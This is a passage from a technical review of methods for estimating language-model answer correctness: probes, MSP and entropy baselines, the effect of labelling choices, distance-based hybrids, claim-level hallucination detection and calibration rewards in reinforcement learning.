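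Using other features did not improve the probes. With the same network and training data, attention weights scored almost as well as middle-layer hidden states in the leave-one-out test (0.28 against 0.29) but worse after training on a different task (0.13 against 0.25). Token probabilities worked poorly as the only input to a trained estimator, although MSP, which combines them by a fixed rule, was the strongest baseline on short answers.

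The network's design had little effect on scores on new data. SAPLMA scored similarly with one more layer or up to two fewer, as did small transformers given the same hidden states. Linear probes trained by gradient descent did about as well, scoring 0.24 in the leave-one-out test and 0.26 after training on a different task. When Stacey and colleagues instead solved directly for the best-fitting weights, the scores fell to 0.12 and 0.05, probably because such a solution, with more weights than training examples, can reproduce the training grades exactly, including their errors. This effect of the fitting method may also help reconcile the result with Srey and colleagues' finding that linear probes transfer better than larger ones.

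Lee and colleagues reached a similar view from in-distribution tests on ready-made responses. A logistic regression with a penalty on large weights achieved an AUROC of 0.952, matching or beating twelve other designs. They attribute most of the apparent need for complex probes to the difficulty of estimating how thousands of dimensions vary together, and they find little sign of a curved boundary that a larger network could exploit.

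### How the correctness label changes the verdict

All the results for probes in this section so far, apart from Lee and colleagues', used AlignScore for training, and nearly all used it for testing too. Stacey and colleagues also graded the test answers with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order, and with GPT-5 as a judge. The probe below is always the same middle-layer SAPLMA on Llama, trained on AlignScore:

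| Label used for testing | Short, in distribution | Short, leave-one-out | Short, several datasets, different task | Long, in distribution | Long, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

The probe looks considerably more robust when the judge, rather than AlignScore, is used to label answers. After training on summaries, it keeps 71% of its in-distribution PRR on short answers with the judge's labels, compared with 56% with AlignScore. Much of the difference comes from SciQ, where PRR in that setting rises from 0.35 to 0.63, while on TriviaQA it barely changes. Stacey and colleagues report judge-based results only for SAPLMA, so it is unknown how far MSP would stay ahead under the same labels.

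For long answers, the label can decide whether a probe appears to work at all. On PubMedQA, Stacey and colleagues varied the label for training as well as for testing:

| Training label | Test label | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
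| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

A probe trained on the judge's grades for summaries has a PRR of 0.46 on PubMedQA when the judge also grades the test answers, and 0.13 when AlignScore grades them. The judge and AlignScore evidently measure different things. For example, some of the model's PubMedQA answers are just "yes" or "no", and AlignScore gives these low scores even though they may be correct. Part of the PRR of a probe trained on AlignScore can therefore come from distinguishing bare answers from explained ones.

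The same quirk may have harmed MSP, which tends to be high for very short answers. On Gemma, normalising for length raised PRR on PubMedQA from −0.21 to 0.20, which is consistent with length being the problem. On Llama, normalising barely changed PRR, so length cannot fully explain MSP's failure on long answers.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out when bad labels do real damage. If the label's errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 and leave the ranking of methods intact. Their formula simplifies to

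measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

where a is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and b is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If both are 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 appear as 0.74 and 0.66.

The ranking can change if something affects both the label's errors and the score. Answer length is an obvious candidate, because MSP falls with every added token and ROUGE-L falls when an answer adds words that are not in the reference. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right and 40 are wrong, and that half of each group is long. A score that depends only on length, with short answers scored higher, has an AUROC of 0.50. If 12 of the 30 long right answers are mislabeled as wrong, its measured AUROC rises to 0.62.

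Santilli and colleagues found this pattern across seven kinds of label, eight uncertainty scores, four datasets and four models. How well MSP, perplexity and trained probes ranked varied dramatically with the label. A baseline based only on answer length was competitive under labels based on word overlap, but came last under a language-model judge. They also collected four human judgements for each of 450 answers. The language-model judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human judgements, and AlignScore did not depend on length for these one-sentence answers. This supports ProbeDrift's use of AlignScore for short answers, but not its use for summaries or PubMedQA. In Stacey and colleagues' own check, AlignScore also matched human preferences better on short answers than on summaries. One of them compared 50 pairs of answers per dataset, and AlignScore's agreement with those preferences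 was 0.84 on SciQ and TriviaQA but only 0.32 on XSum, where 0 means no relation and 1 means full agreement.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how the choice of correctness labels affects AUROC, but only for training-free scores. For Mistral 7B on NQ-Open, the AUROC of perplexity was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The paper reports a drop of 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower figure; dividing by the higher figure gives 31%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average AUROC of perplexity was almost the same under both labels, and semantic entropy was fairly stable on both models. Large drops therefore don't occur for every model and score, but they are large enough to reverse a comparison between a probe and a weak baseline.

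Mistral's wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels, so the link between length and error is not only a result of flawed labels. The average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713, close to the 0.732 of semantic entropy. Santilli and colleagues had asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for wrong answers to be longer and may explain why length did so badly in their test.

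Language-model judges also need checking. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human labels for 900 answers using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Two people's labels agreed at 0.81. GPT-5.4's labels for Mistral 7B's answers agreed with the human labels at only 0.02 when the prompt required the reference to support everything in the answer, and at 0.62 when the prompt counted only contradictions and false claims as errors. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 0.7 with either prompt. The first prompt penalised correct answers that added true details missing from a short reference, so a careless prompt can bring back the bias against long answers that the judge was supposed to remove.

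A probe trained and tested on the same judge's grades may also appear better than it is. If the grades favour a certain style, the probe can learn that bias and score higher on the test because of it, which is a case of the shared error that Santilli and colleagues describe. This could account for some of the 0.46 on PubMedQA, and an independent set of human labels would make it possible to measure how much.

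### Distance from the training data as a sign of error

Vazhentsev and colleagues' work is the most direct challenge to the pessimistic reading of ProbeDrift, since their abstract reports strong generalisation to new data. Their features are distances. Let μ be the average hidden state of a reference set and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how much the states vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new hidden state h, used here in squared form, is

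D(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a state is from the average, relative to the usual spread in that direction. Suppose the states have a standard deviation of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along another, and the two are uncorrelated. A state 2 units from the average along the first axis has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, and a state 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of (2/0.5)² = 16.

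Vazhentsev and colleagues build the reference set only from the tokens of good answers. For a new answer, they compute each token's distance from this set at every layer, then average over the tokens to get one number per layer. They compress these numbers to ten and fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality. A second version subtracts the distance to a background set of ordinary text, so that generally unusual states count for less. The features are few and have a clear meaning, which should limit overfitting, but on a new dataset nearly every answer may be far from the reference set, whether it is right or wrong.

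The hybrids combine the trained score with MSP. If, by the trained score, an answer is close to the training data, the hybrid ranks it by MSP alone. Otherwise, it uses a weighted mixture of the answer's MSP rank and its trained-score rank. In a leave-one-out test on Llama-3.1-8B, with 400 answers from each training dataset, the better hybrid had an average rank of 1.71 among eight methods, and MSP came second with 2.29.

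Average ranks hide the size of the differences. These are the PRRs behind them, with AlignScore as the label except for MMLU, where it is accuracy:

| Held-out dataset | Hybrid (HUQ-SATRMD) | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| SamSum | 0.229 | 0.218 |
| MedQUAD | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.283 | 0.277 |
| SciQ | 0.644 | 0.582 |
| MMLU | 0.770 | 0.405 |

The hybrid clearly beat MSP on two datasets and roughly tied with it on three. Most of the total gain came from MMLU, where MSP was unusually weak on Llama. On Gemma, MSP scored 0.784 on MMLU, and the hybrid did slightly worse even when Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on MMLU itself. They ran the leave-one-out test only on Llama, so the large gain may not carry over to other models.

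Their supervised baseline was also weak. Middle-layer SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.09 on SciQ in their leave-one-out test and 0.57 in ProbeDrift's. Variation between training runs is much too small to explain the gap, so the cause is probably the mix of training data or an implementation detail, such as which tokens the probe reads.

ProbeDrift only partly confirms the original claim. The hybrids were among the best methods in the leave-one-out test on short answers, the kind of shift Vazhentsev and colleagues had used. But when the hybrids were trained on MedQUAD or summaries, their PRR on Llama fell to between −0.14 and 0.25. Vazhentsev and colleagues had advised caution outside the domain of the training data.

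### Handing over to MSP when the data look unfamiliar

The older hybrids give the trained score more influence on answers that look unfamiliar, where ProbeDrift found trained scores least reliable. Stacey and colleagues reversed this in a method they call *Hybrid Back-Off*. They compute an answer's Mahalanobis distance from the training data and find its rank R among the training answers' own distances, scaled so that 0 is the closest and 1 the furthest. The weight on MSP is then

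w = R + 0.5 if R ≤ 0.5, and w = 1 otherwise

and middle-layer SAPLMA gets the remaining 1 − w. An answer with R = 0.2 gets 70% of its score from MSP and 30% from the probe. Any answer further out than the median training answer is scored by MSP alone. Even without a shift, that applies to about half of all answers, and the average weight on the probe is only one eighth.

For short answers, the PRRs were:

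| Model and method | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Other three settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, back-off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama, MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, back-off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemma, MSP | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The method beats MSP in distribution and matches it in the three harder settings, where it is robust because it gives the probe no weight and so becomes MSP. The leave-one-out test is the difficult case, because the new data resemble the training data enough for the probe to keep some weight. The result there was a small gain on Llama and a small loss on Gemma. Part of the gain on Llama comes from SciQ, which Stacey and colleagues had used to choose between two versions of the method. On the other two datasets, the lead over MSP was 0.02.

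On long answers, the method backs off to MSP, which performs at chance level there. In distribution, the method scored 0.20 on Llama and 0.03 on Gemma, compared with 0.32 on both for the probe alone. Its scores were close to zero or negative everywhere else. A usable version would need a training-free score that works on long text.

Probe outputs and MSP are on different scales, so the method first converts each to a rank within the whole test set. This causes no problem in an experiment, but a system that has to accept or reject one answer at a time has no test set to rank it in. It could rank each new answer against a stored batch of earlier ones, although that batch may no longer resemble the incoming questions.

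### Why earlier papers were more optimistic

Stacey and colleagues surveyed 16 papers on supervised estimators from 2024 onwards. Three had no out-of-distribution test. Of the other 13, by their count, 54% tested only one type of shift, 46% had no strong training-free baseline such as MSP or perplexity, and 61% did not compare against a simple probe on a middle layer.

Among the 13 papers, those that reported beating every baseline on new data more often lacked a strong training-free baseline. Four of the seven papers that reported this lacked one, including Kapoor and colleagues' work on fine-tuning, compared with two of the six that made no such claim. The numbers are small, but they fit the pattern in ProbeDrift, where many transferred probes beat chance but almost none beats MSP on short answers.

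The three remaining positive papers did include a strong training-free baseline, and ProbeDrift tested methods from all three. Vazhentsev and colleagues' method uses distances, Shelmanov and colleagues' uses attention heads, and Obeso and colleagues' is a ready-made probe trained with a LoRA adapter on 10,000 examples that mark which names and other details in a text are invented. On short answers, this probe averaged a PRR of 0.38 on Llama, against 0.57 for MSP, and on long answers it performed at chance. But the probe and the attention-head method were both built to find errors inside a longer text, and ProbeDrift used them to give one score per answer. A summary with nine true statements and one false one has no natural single label, so failure on that task doesn't show how well such methods judge the statements separately.

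## From benchmark questions to claims in long texts

A summary can contain both true and false statements, so *claim-level scoring* labels and scores each one separately. A language model splits the text into single factual claims, a checker marks each claim as supported or not, and the uncertainty estimator scores each claim from the tokens that express it. Suppose a model writes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won three Nobel Prizes". The sentence contains three claims, and only the number of prizes is wrong. The probability of the whole sentence combines the model's uncertainty about all three claims, whereas the score for the last claim depends on the tokens "three Nobel Prizes".

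Splitting also removes much of the variation in answer length that distorted MSP in the tests on whole answers. Each long text provides a dozen or more labelled examples, but every label depends on the splitter as well as the checker. Papers that score claims or smaller parts of a text report much better transfer than ProbeDrift did.

### Estimators trained on biographies and tested on other subjects

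Shelmanov and colleagues trained their uncertainty head, which reads attention weights and token probabilities, on 3,300 biographies written by Mistral 7B Instruct. GPT-4o split the biographies into 57,671 claims and labelled each as supported, unsupported or unknown. For each claim, it generated lengthy reasoning before reducing the verdict to one word. Labelling one model's biographies cost about $100. The test set contained 100 more biographies and 100 texts on each of seven new subjects: cities, movies, inventions, books, artworks, landmarks and historical events.

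The table gives AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, for detecting unsupported claims. Maximum claim probability is MSP restricted to a claim's tokens. Claim-conditioned probability, the strongest training-free score, uses an entailment model to discount uncertainty about how a claim is worded.

| Method | Biographies | Average of seven new subjects | Books | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
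| Random | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Maximum claim probability | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Learned head | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The head beats the best training-free score by about as much on other subjects (0.17 on average) as on biographies (0.16). It also keeps a lead in other languages. A head trained on English biographies written by Gemma 2 9B beat the best training-free score by 0.09 on Russian biographies, 0.10 on Chinese ones and 0.13 on German ones.

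The design of the head cannot be the whole explanation, because SAPLMA transferred too. It beat claim-conditioned probability on five of the seven new subjects, tied on movies and lost only on inventions. In ProbeDrift, however, SAPLMA lost to MSP on short answers in every out-of-distribution setting. The more likely explanation is the kind of shift, since Shelmanov and colleagues changed only the subject. They prompted the model with "Tell me a bio of" a person for biographies and with near-copies such as "Tell me about the landmark" for other subjects. Each time, the model wrote an encyclopaedic text about something famous from memory, and GPT-4o split and labelled it in the same way.

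Another experiment by Shelmanov and colleagues also suggests that the new subjects were not a severe shift. When they added texts on six of the seven other subjects to the training data and tested on the seventh, the average rose only from 0.44 to 0.45. Under a severe shift, the added texts should have helped much more, though they read the small gains as a sign that more varied data would help further. When Stacey and colleagues changed the task as well, the same kind of head fell below chance on short answers.

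Shelmanov and colleagues also tried other inputs to the head. With the same architecture, the head scored 0.642 on held-out biographies using attention and probabilities, and 0.582 using hidden states alone. The hidden-state version began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while the attention version might not overfit even after ten. This comparison is in distribution, so it does not establish that attention features transfer better.

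### Flagging invented names and dates as the model writes

A text can't be split into claims until at least one sentence is finished. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) instead scored *entities* such as names, dates and citations, whose tokens can be judged as soon as they appear. Five models answered prompts asking for detailed facts about general topics, famous people, scholarly references and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity and labeled it supported, unsupported or lacking sufficient information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as invented. Together with some TriviaQA answers, these responses made up a training set of about 25,000 texts.

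The estimator is a linear probe on a late layer, with or without LoRA adapters, and it gives every token a probability of belonging to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. This matters for training, because in a wrong "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong, and a label on every token would teach the probe that "born in" is an error. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two losses:

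loss = (1 − ω) · Σ_tokens w_i · CE(y_i, p_i) + ω · Σ_entities CE(y_s, max p_i)

CE is the cross-entropy, p_i is the probe's output for token i, and y_i and y_s are the labels of the token and the entity. The weight w_i counts tokens inside entities ten times as much as others. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later has to give a high score to only one token of an invented entity, while giving low scores to all tokens of a genuine one.

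The training-free rivals were perplexity, token entropy and a version of semantic entropy adapted to long texts. HealthBench (medical questions with long answers) and MATH (competition mathematics) were absent from the training data. The table gives AUROC:

| Model and test data | Best training-free score | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LongFact | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
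| Llama-3.1-8B, HealthBench | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, LongFact | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, HealthBench | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, TriviaQA | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

On long texts, the probes lead by 0.09 to 0.26. They do as well on HealthBench's medical questions as on LongFact, the source of some of the training prompts. The shift to medical questions was probably small, since the training prompts already included topics such as viral DNA replication and also asked for long factual answers.

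MATH is a harder test because it changes the task. A solution has no entities to check, so Obeso and colleagues scored each one by its single highest token score. The LoRA probe's AUROC was higher than that of the best training-free method by 0.03 on the smaller model and 0.08 on the larger one. The linear probe matched the best training-free method on the smaller model. This is among the better results for trained estimators on a new task. However, the highest token score tends to rise with the number of tokens, so if wrong solutions are longer than right ones, length alone would produce some of this AUROC. Comparing the probes with a baseline that uses only solution length would show how much.

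Obeso and colleagues also found that linear probes transfer better from long texts to short answers than the reverse. Probes trained only on long texts lost less than 0.05 AUROC on TriviaQA compared with probes trained on TriviaQA itself. Probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long texts than probes trained on long texts, no matter how many trivia answers they were trained on. However, long texts are much harder to label than short answers.

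The labels contain many errors. To measure them, Obeso and colleagues inserted known mistakes into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The annotation method caught 80.6% of the mistakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If those rates held for the test data, and the labelling errors were independent of the probe's scores, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of about 0.82, according to Santilli and colleagues' formula. But the LoRA probes scored about 0.90 on long texts. Either the labels are more accurate on text that models write themselves, or the probes have learned some of the annotator's mistakes, which raises their measured AUROC. In a check of 50 entities from the models' own texts, a person agreed with the annotator on 84%, which is consistent with both explanations.

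Even if we take the AUROC of 0.90 at face value, the LoRA probes make many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine entities, they detect about 70% of the invented ones. In a text with 80 genuine entities and 20 invented ones, that would mean about 14 correct warnings, 8 false alarms and 6 missed invented entities. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for deployment. When they used the probes to make a model abstain on short factual questions, meaningfully reducing the wrong answers also eliminated about half of the right ones.

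A probe trained on one model's texts also worked on texts by the other four, typically scoring within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of its performance on texts by the model it was trained on. Larger models made better detectors, and every detector was better at detecting errors by small models than errors by large ones. A probe that relied on the writing model's internal uncertainty could not transfer between writers, because the reading model does not share that uncertainty. The transfer fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that one model can learn to judge another's answers, and it suggests that much of what these probes use is the reading model's knowledge of the facts.

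Simpler methods have also produced good results. According to Srey and colleagues, *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes on final hidden states detect false claims in long texts, and that they carry over to other entities and to other models' texts. Here too, the text format stays roughly the same between training and test.

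### Which features survive a change of format

Srey and colleagues distinguished a change of dataset from a change of question format. They grouped seven benchmarks by format: short answer (TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA), yes-or-no (BoolQ and StrategyQA) and multiple choice (CommonsenseQA and ARC). They trained linear probes on about 800 answers from one dataset, then tested them on the same dataset, on others in the same group and on datasets from other groups. The table below gives the AUROCs. The first column of results averages five models and the other two come from Qwen-3-8B alone, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

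| Input to the probe | Same dataset | Other dataset, same format | Different format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, average over tokens and layers | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Hidden state, last token and layer | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to the two preceding tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest output probabilities | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |

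The *lookback ratio* measures, for each attention head, how strongly the model attends to the prompt relative to the text it has written. It was the best input for a new dataset in the same format and close to useless in a new format. Attention to the preceding tokens, the main input to Shelmanov and colleagues' uncertainty head, shows the same pattern. This would explain why the uncertainty head did so well on new subjects, where prompts and texts kept their form, and so badly in ProbeDrift. Attention weights depend heavily on a text's layout, which is very different for "Answer: B" after a list of options than for a name after a trivia question.

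*Internal variance* was the only input that kept nearly all of its performance. It consists of just three numbers. Circular variance measures how much the layers disagree about direction. If h_l is the hidden state at layer l, averaged over the answer's tokens, and L is the number of layers, then

circular variance = 1 − ‖ (1/(L+1)) · Σ_l h_l / ‖h_l‖ ‖

where the sum also includes the input to the first layer. The result is 0 if all these vectors point the same way. Two vectors at right angles have an average of length 0.71 once each is scaled to length 1, which gives a circular variance of 0.29. Another number is the logarithm of the determinant of the covariance matrix between layers, divided by the number of vectors, which is low when the layers nearly repeat one another. The remaining number is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities.

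The *ten highest output probabilities* are simpler. At each token of the answer, the method sorts the next-token probabilities and keeps the top ten, then averages the probability at each rank over the whole answer. These ten numbers show whether the model tended to put most of the probability on one token or spread it over several, but not which tokens they were.

Compression like this could help because it limits what a probe can learn. With three weights instead of thousands, training can adjust only how much each number counts and in which direction. Compression also removes most of the information about subject and format that a shortcut would need.

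A small number of dimensions is not enough, though. The top output probabilities, which Srey and colleagues list among the robust features, lose less than the last hidden state in a new format, but they start lower and still end slightly below it. The layer-by-layer distances that Vazhentsev and colleagues use are also compact, with one number per layer, and scored 0.458. Probes given only entropy scored 0.421. A probe with a single input learns little more than whether high values indicate right or wrong answers, so it ranks answers backwards if that relation is reversed in the new data.

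Srey and colleagues saw this when they used circular variance or the log-determinant alone. Probes from different sources sometimes gave nearly opposite rankings for the same test dataset. It is unclear why the three numbers work so much better together than separately. Internal variance may also be the best feature only on Qwen-3-8B, since the order of the features changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B and no feature was best on both models.

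### Short-answer probes applied to long texts

In the second half of their study, Srey and colleagues trained probes only on about 7,000 answers from the seven short benchmarks, then applied them to claims in long texts. This changed the subject, task, answer format and unit being scored all at once. Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote up to 512 tokens about each of 500 entities, mostly using Shelmanov and colleagues' prompts. The nine domains were two sets of biographies and the same seven other subjects.

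They built the training data from direct answers, because asking for a one-sentence explanation first generally made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart on multiple-choice questions. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite judged whether short answers to questions without fixed options were correct. On 100 SciQ answers, its labels agreed with a person's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, while AlignScore, with scores above 0.5 counted as right, reached only 0.22. Stacey and colleagues found an agreement of 0.84 for AlignScore on SciQ, but they compared pairs of answers, so AlignScore may rank answers well even if 0.5 is a poor cut-off.

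However, Gemini was a poor judge of long texts, marking all 104 claims in a sample about books as true. Srey and colleagues therefore switched to GPT-5.4-Mini for the test labels, so the distribution shift also includes a change of judge.

The table gives average AUROCs over eight domains, leaving out one set of biographies that Srey and colleagues used to train other probes. The standard errors are about 0.01.

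| Method | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Probe, lookback ratio | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Probe, top ten probabilities at every layer | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Probe, internal variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Average of the three preceding probes | 0.673 | 0.615 | 0.660 |
| Token entropy, training-free | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
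| Energy, training-free | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples, training-free | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

*Energy* is computed from the model's logits before they become probabilities, so it also reflects the overall size of the logits. The probe on all layers applies the model's output layer to each intermediate hidden state and keeps the ten highest probabilities from each.

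The raw hidden state is among the best inputs in distribution but performs close to chance here. The compressed features remain modestly predictive and match semantic entropy, which needs five extra samples. Srey and colleagues therefore recommend such probes as a low-compute starting point when the target data has no labels. But token entropy needs neither extra samples nor correctness labels, and it performs as well as the internal-variance probe on Qwen and Llama and slightly better on Gemma. Entropy is one of that probe's three inputs, so the other two inputs and the 7,000 labelled answers did not improve average performance over entropy alone.

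Results for single domains vary much more:

| Model and domain | Probe, top ten probabilities at every layer | Token entropy | Semantic entropy from five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, movies | 0.801 | 0.763 | 0.701 |
| Qwen, cities | 0.665 | 0.727 | 0.683 |
| Qwen, events | 0.618 | 0.571 | 0.622 |
| Gemma, movies | 0.631 | 0.638 | 0.727 |
| Gemma, inventions | 0.717 | 0.724 | 0.673 |
| Llama, movies | 0.661 | 0.727 | 0.698 |
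| Llama, landmarks | 0.608 | 0.651 | 0.598 |

The probe is the best of the three methods on movies for Qwen and the worst for Gemma and Llama. Some of this variation is noise. Only 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were wrong, and the standard errors in that domain are about 0.05.

These texts answer nearly the same prompts that Shelmanov and colleagues used in their tests, where trained estimators beat token entropy by a wide margin. The main difference is that their head was trained on tens of thousands of claims from long texts by the same model, while these probes were trained only on short answers. This suggests that the head's lead depended on training data in the target format, though its architecture and the different models may also have contributed.

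However, matching the format was not enough when there were few labels. Srey and colleagues also trained probes on 256 claims from the remaining set of biographies. For Qwen, the last-hidden-state probe scored 0.782 on held-out claims from that set but averaged 0.620 over the eight other domains. Token entropy scored 0.669 on the biographies and averaged 0.682 over the other domains.

Part of that drop has little to do with the change of subject. The same probe scored 0.647 on the other set of biographies, where the prompt differed by one word. That set covered different people, and its claims were labelled differently. GPT-5.4-Mini checked claims from the training biographies against supplied evidence and rejected any that the evidence did not fully support, but it judged claims in the other domains without such evidence. It accepted 33% of Qwen's claims in the training biographies and 67%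 in the others. The probe was therefore trained to predict a somewhat different label from the one it was tested on.

Srey and colleagues also let one model score another's claims. When Qwen3-4B read texts that Qwen3-8B had written, the average of the three benchmark-trained probes reached 0.694, slightly above the 0.673 from Qwen3-8B's own internal signals. With Gemma-3-12B as the reader, the average was only 0.623. An open model can therefore score a closed model's claims, though a larger reader will not necessarily do it better.

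## Confidence trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the trained estimators described so far learn from the answers of a model whose own training is finished. A model can also learn to answer and to state its confidence at the same time. In reinforcement learning, the model samples several answers to each training question, a reward function scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual reward for training reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and expressing doubt does not increase the reward.

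### A reward that is highest for the true probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a term for confidence and call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model writes out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

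R = z − (q − z)²

With a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If p is the true probability that the answer is right, the expected reward is

E[R] = p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

E[R] = p² − (p − q)²

The second form is largest when q = p, so a model maximizes its expected reward by stating the true probability that its answer is right. That maximum is p², which grows with p, so the reward also favors giving the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 40% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.16 at a confidence of 0.4 and −0.09 at a confidence of 0.9. An answer with a 60% chance would have an expected reward of 0.36 at a confidence of 0.6.

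The reward needs both the correctness term and the confidence term. Without the correctness term, a model that honestly reports the probability p that its answer is correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is as high for an answer that is certainly wrong as for one that is certainly right. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the confidence term alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, worked out which rewards avoid this problem. The squared penalty avoids it up to a weight of 1, which is the weight RLCR uses. With a larger weight, or with a logarithmic penalty added to a fixed reward for correctness, a wrong answer at low confidence can receive a higher reward than an honest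 attempt.

### Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with only one, and a third with neither, so the model had to detect when evidence was missing.

For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on correctness alone and scored its answers in several ways. One score came from a classifier, a separate Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to predict from the question and written solution whether the answer is right. Another came from a linear probe on the answering model's final layer. A training-free score was the average probability of the answer's tokens. The new datasets were TriviaQA, SimpleQA (obscure facts), CommonsenseQA, GPQA (graduate-level science), GSM8K and MATH-500 (competition mathematics).

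| Score | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six new datasets | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Answer probability, training-free | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Stated confidence, trained on correctness alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Stated confidence, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

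RLCR's ranking held up on the new datasets, but its calibration error (ECE) rose sevenfold. It was still the lowest of the five. The training-free answer probability ranked answers less well on the new data, averaging 0.60, and its scores varied widely by dataset. It scored 0.79 on MATH-500 and 0.78 on GSM8K, ahead of RLCR's 0.72 and 0.74, but 0.50 on TriviaQA and a below-chance 0.42 on SimpleQA.

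RLCR's calibration errors went in opposite directions on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA. The model answered 12% of SimpleQA questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.34, so it must have been mostly overconfident. On CommonsenseQA, it answered 91% correctly and had an ECE of 0.30, so it must have been mostly underconfident. If it was overconfident throughout SimpleQA and underconfident throughout CommonsenseQA, its average confidence was about 46% on the first and 61% on the second. Its confidence was higher on the easier dataset, but the difference was much too small, and no single correction would fix both datasets.

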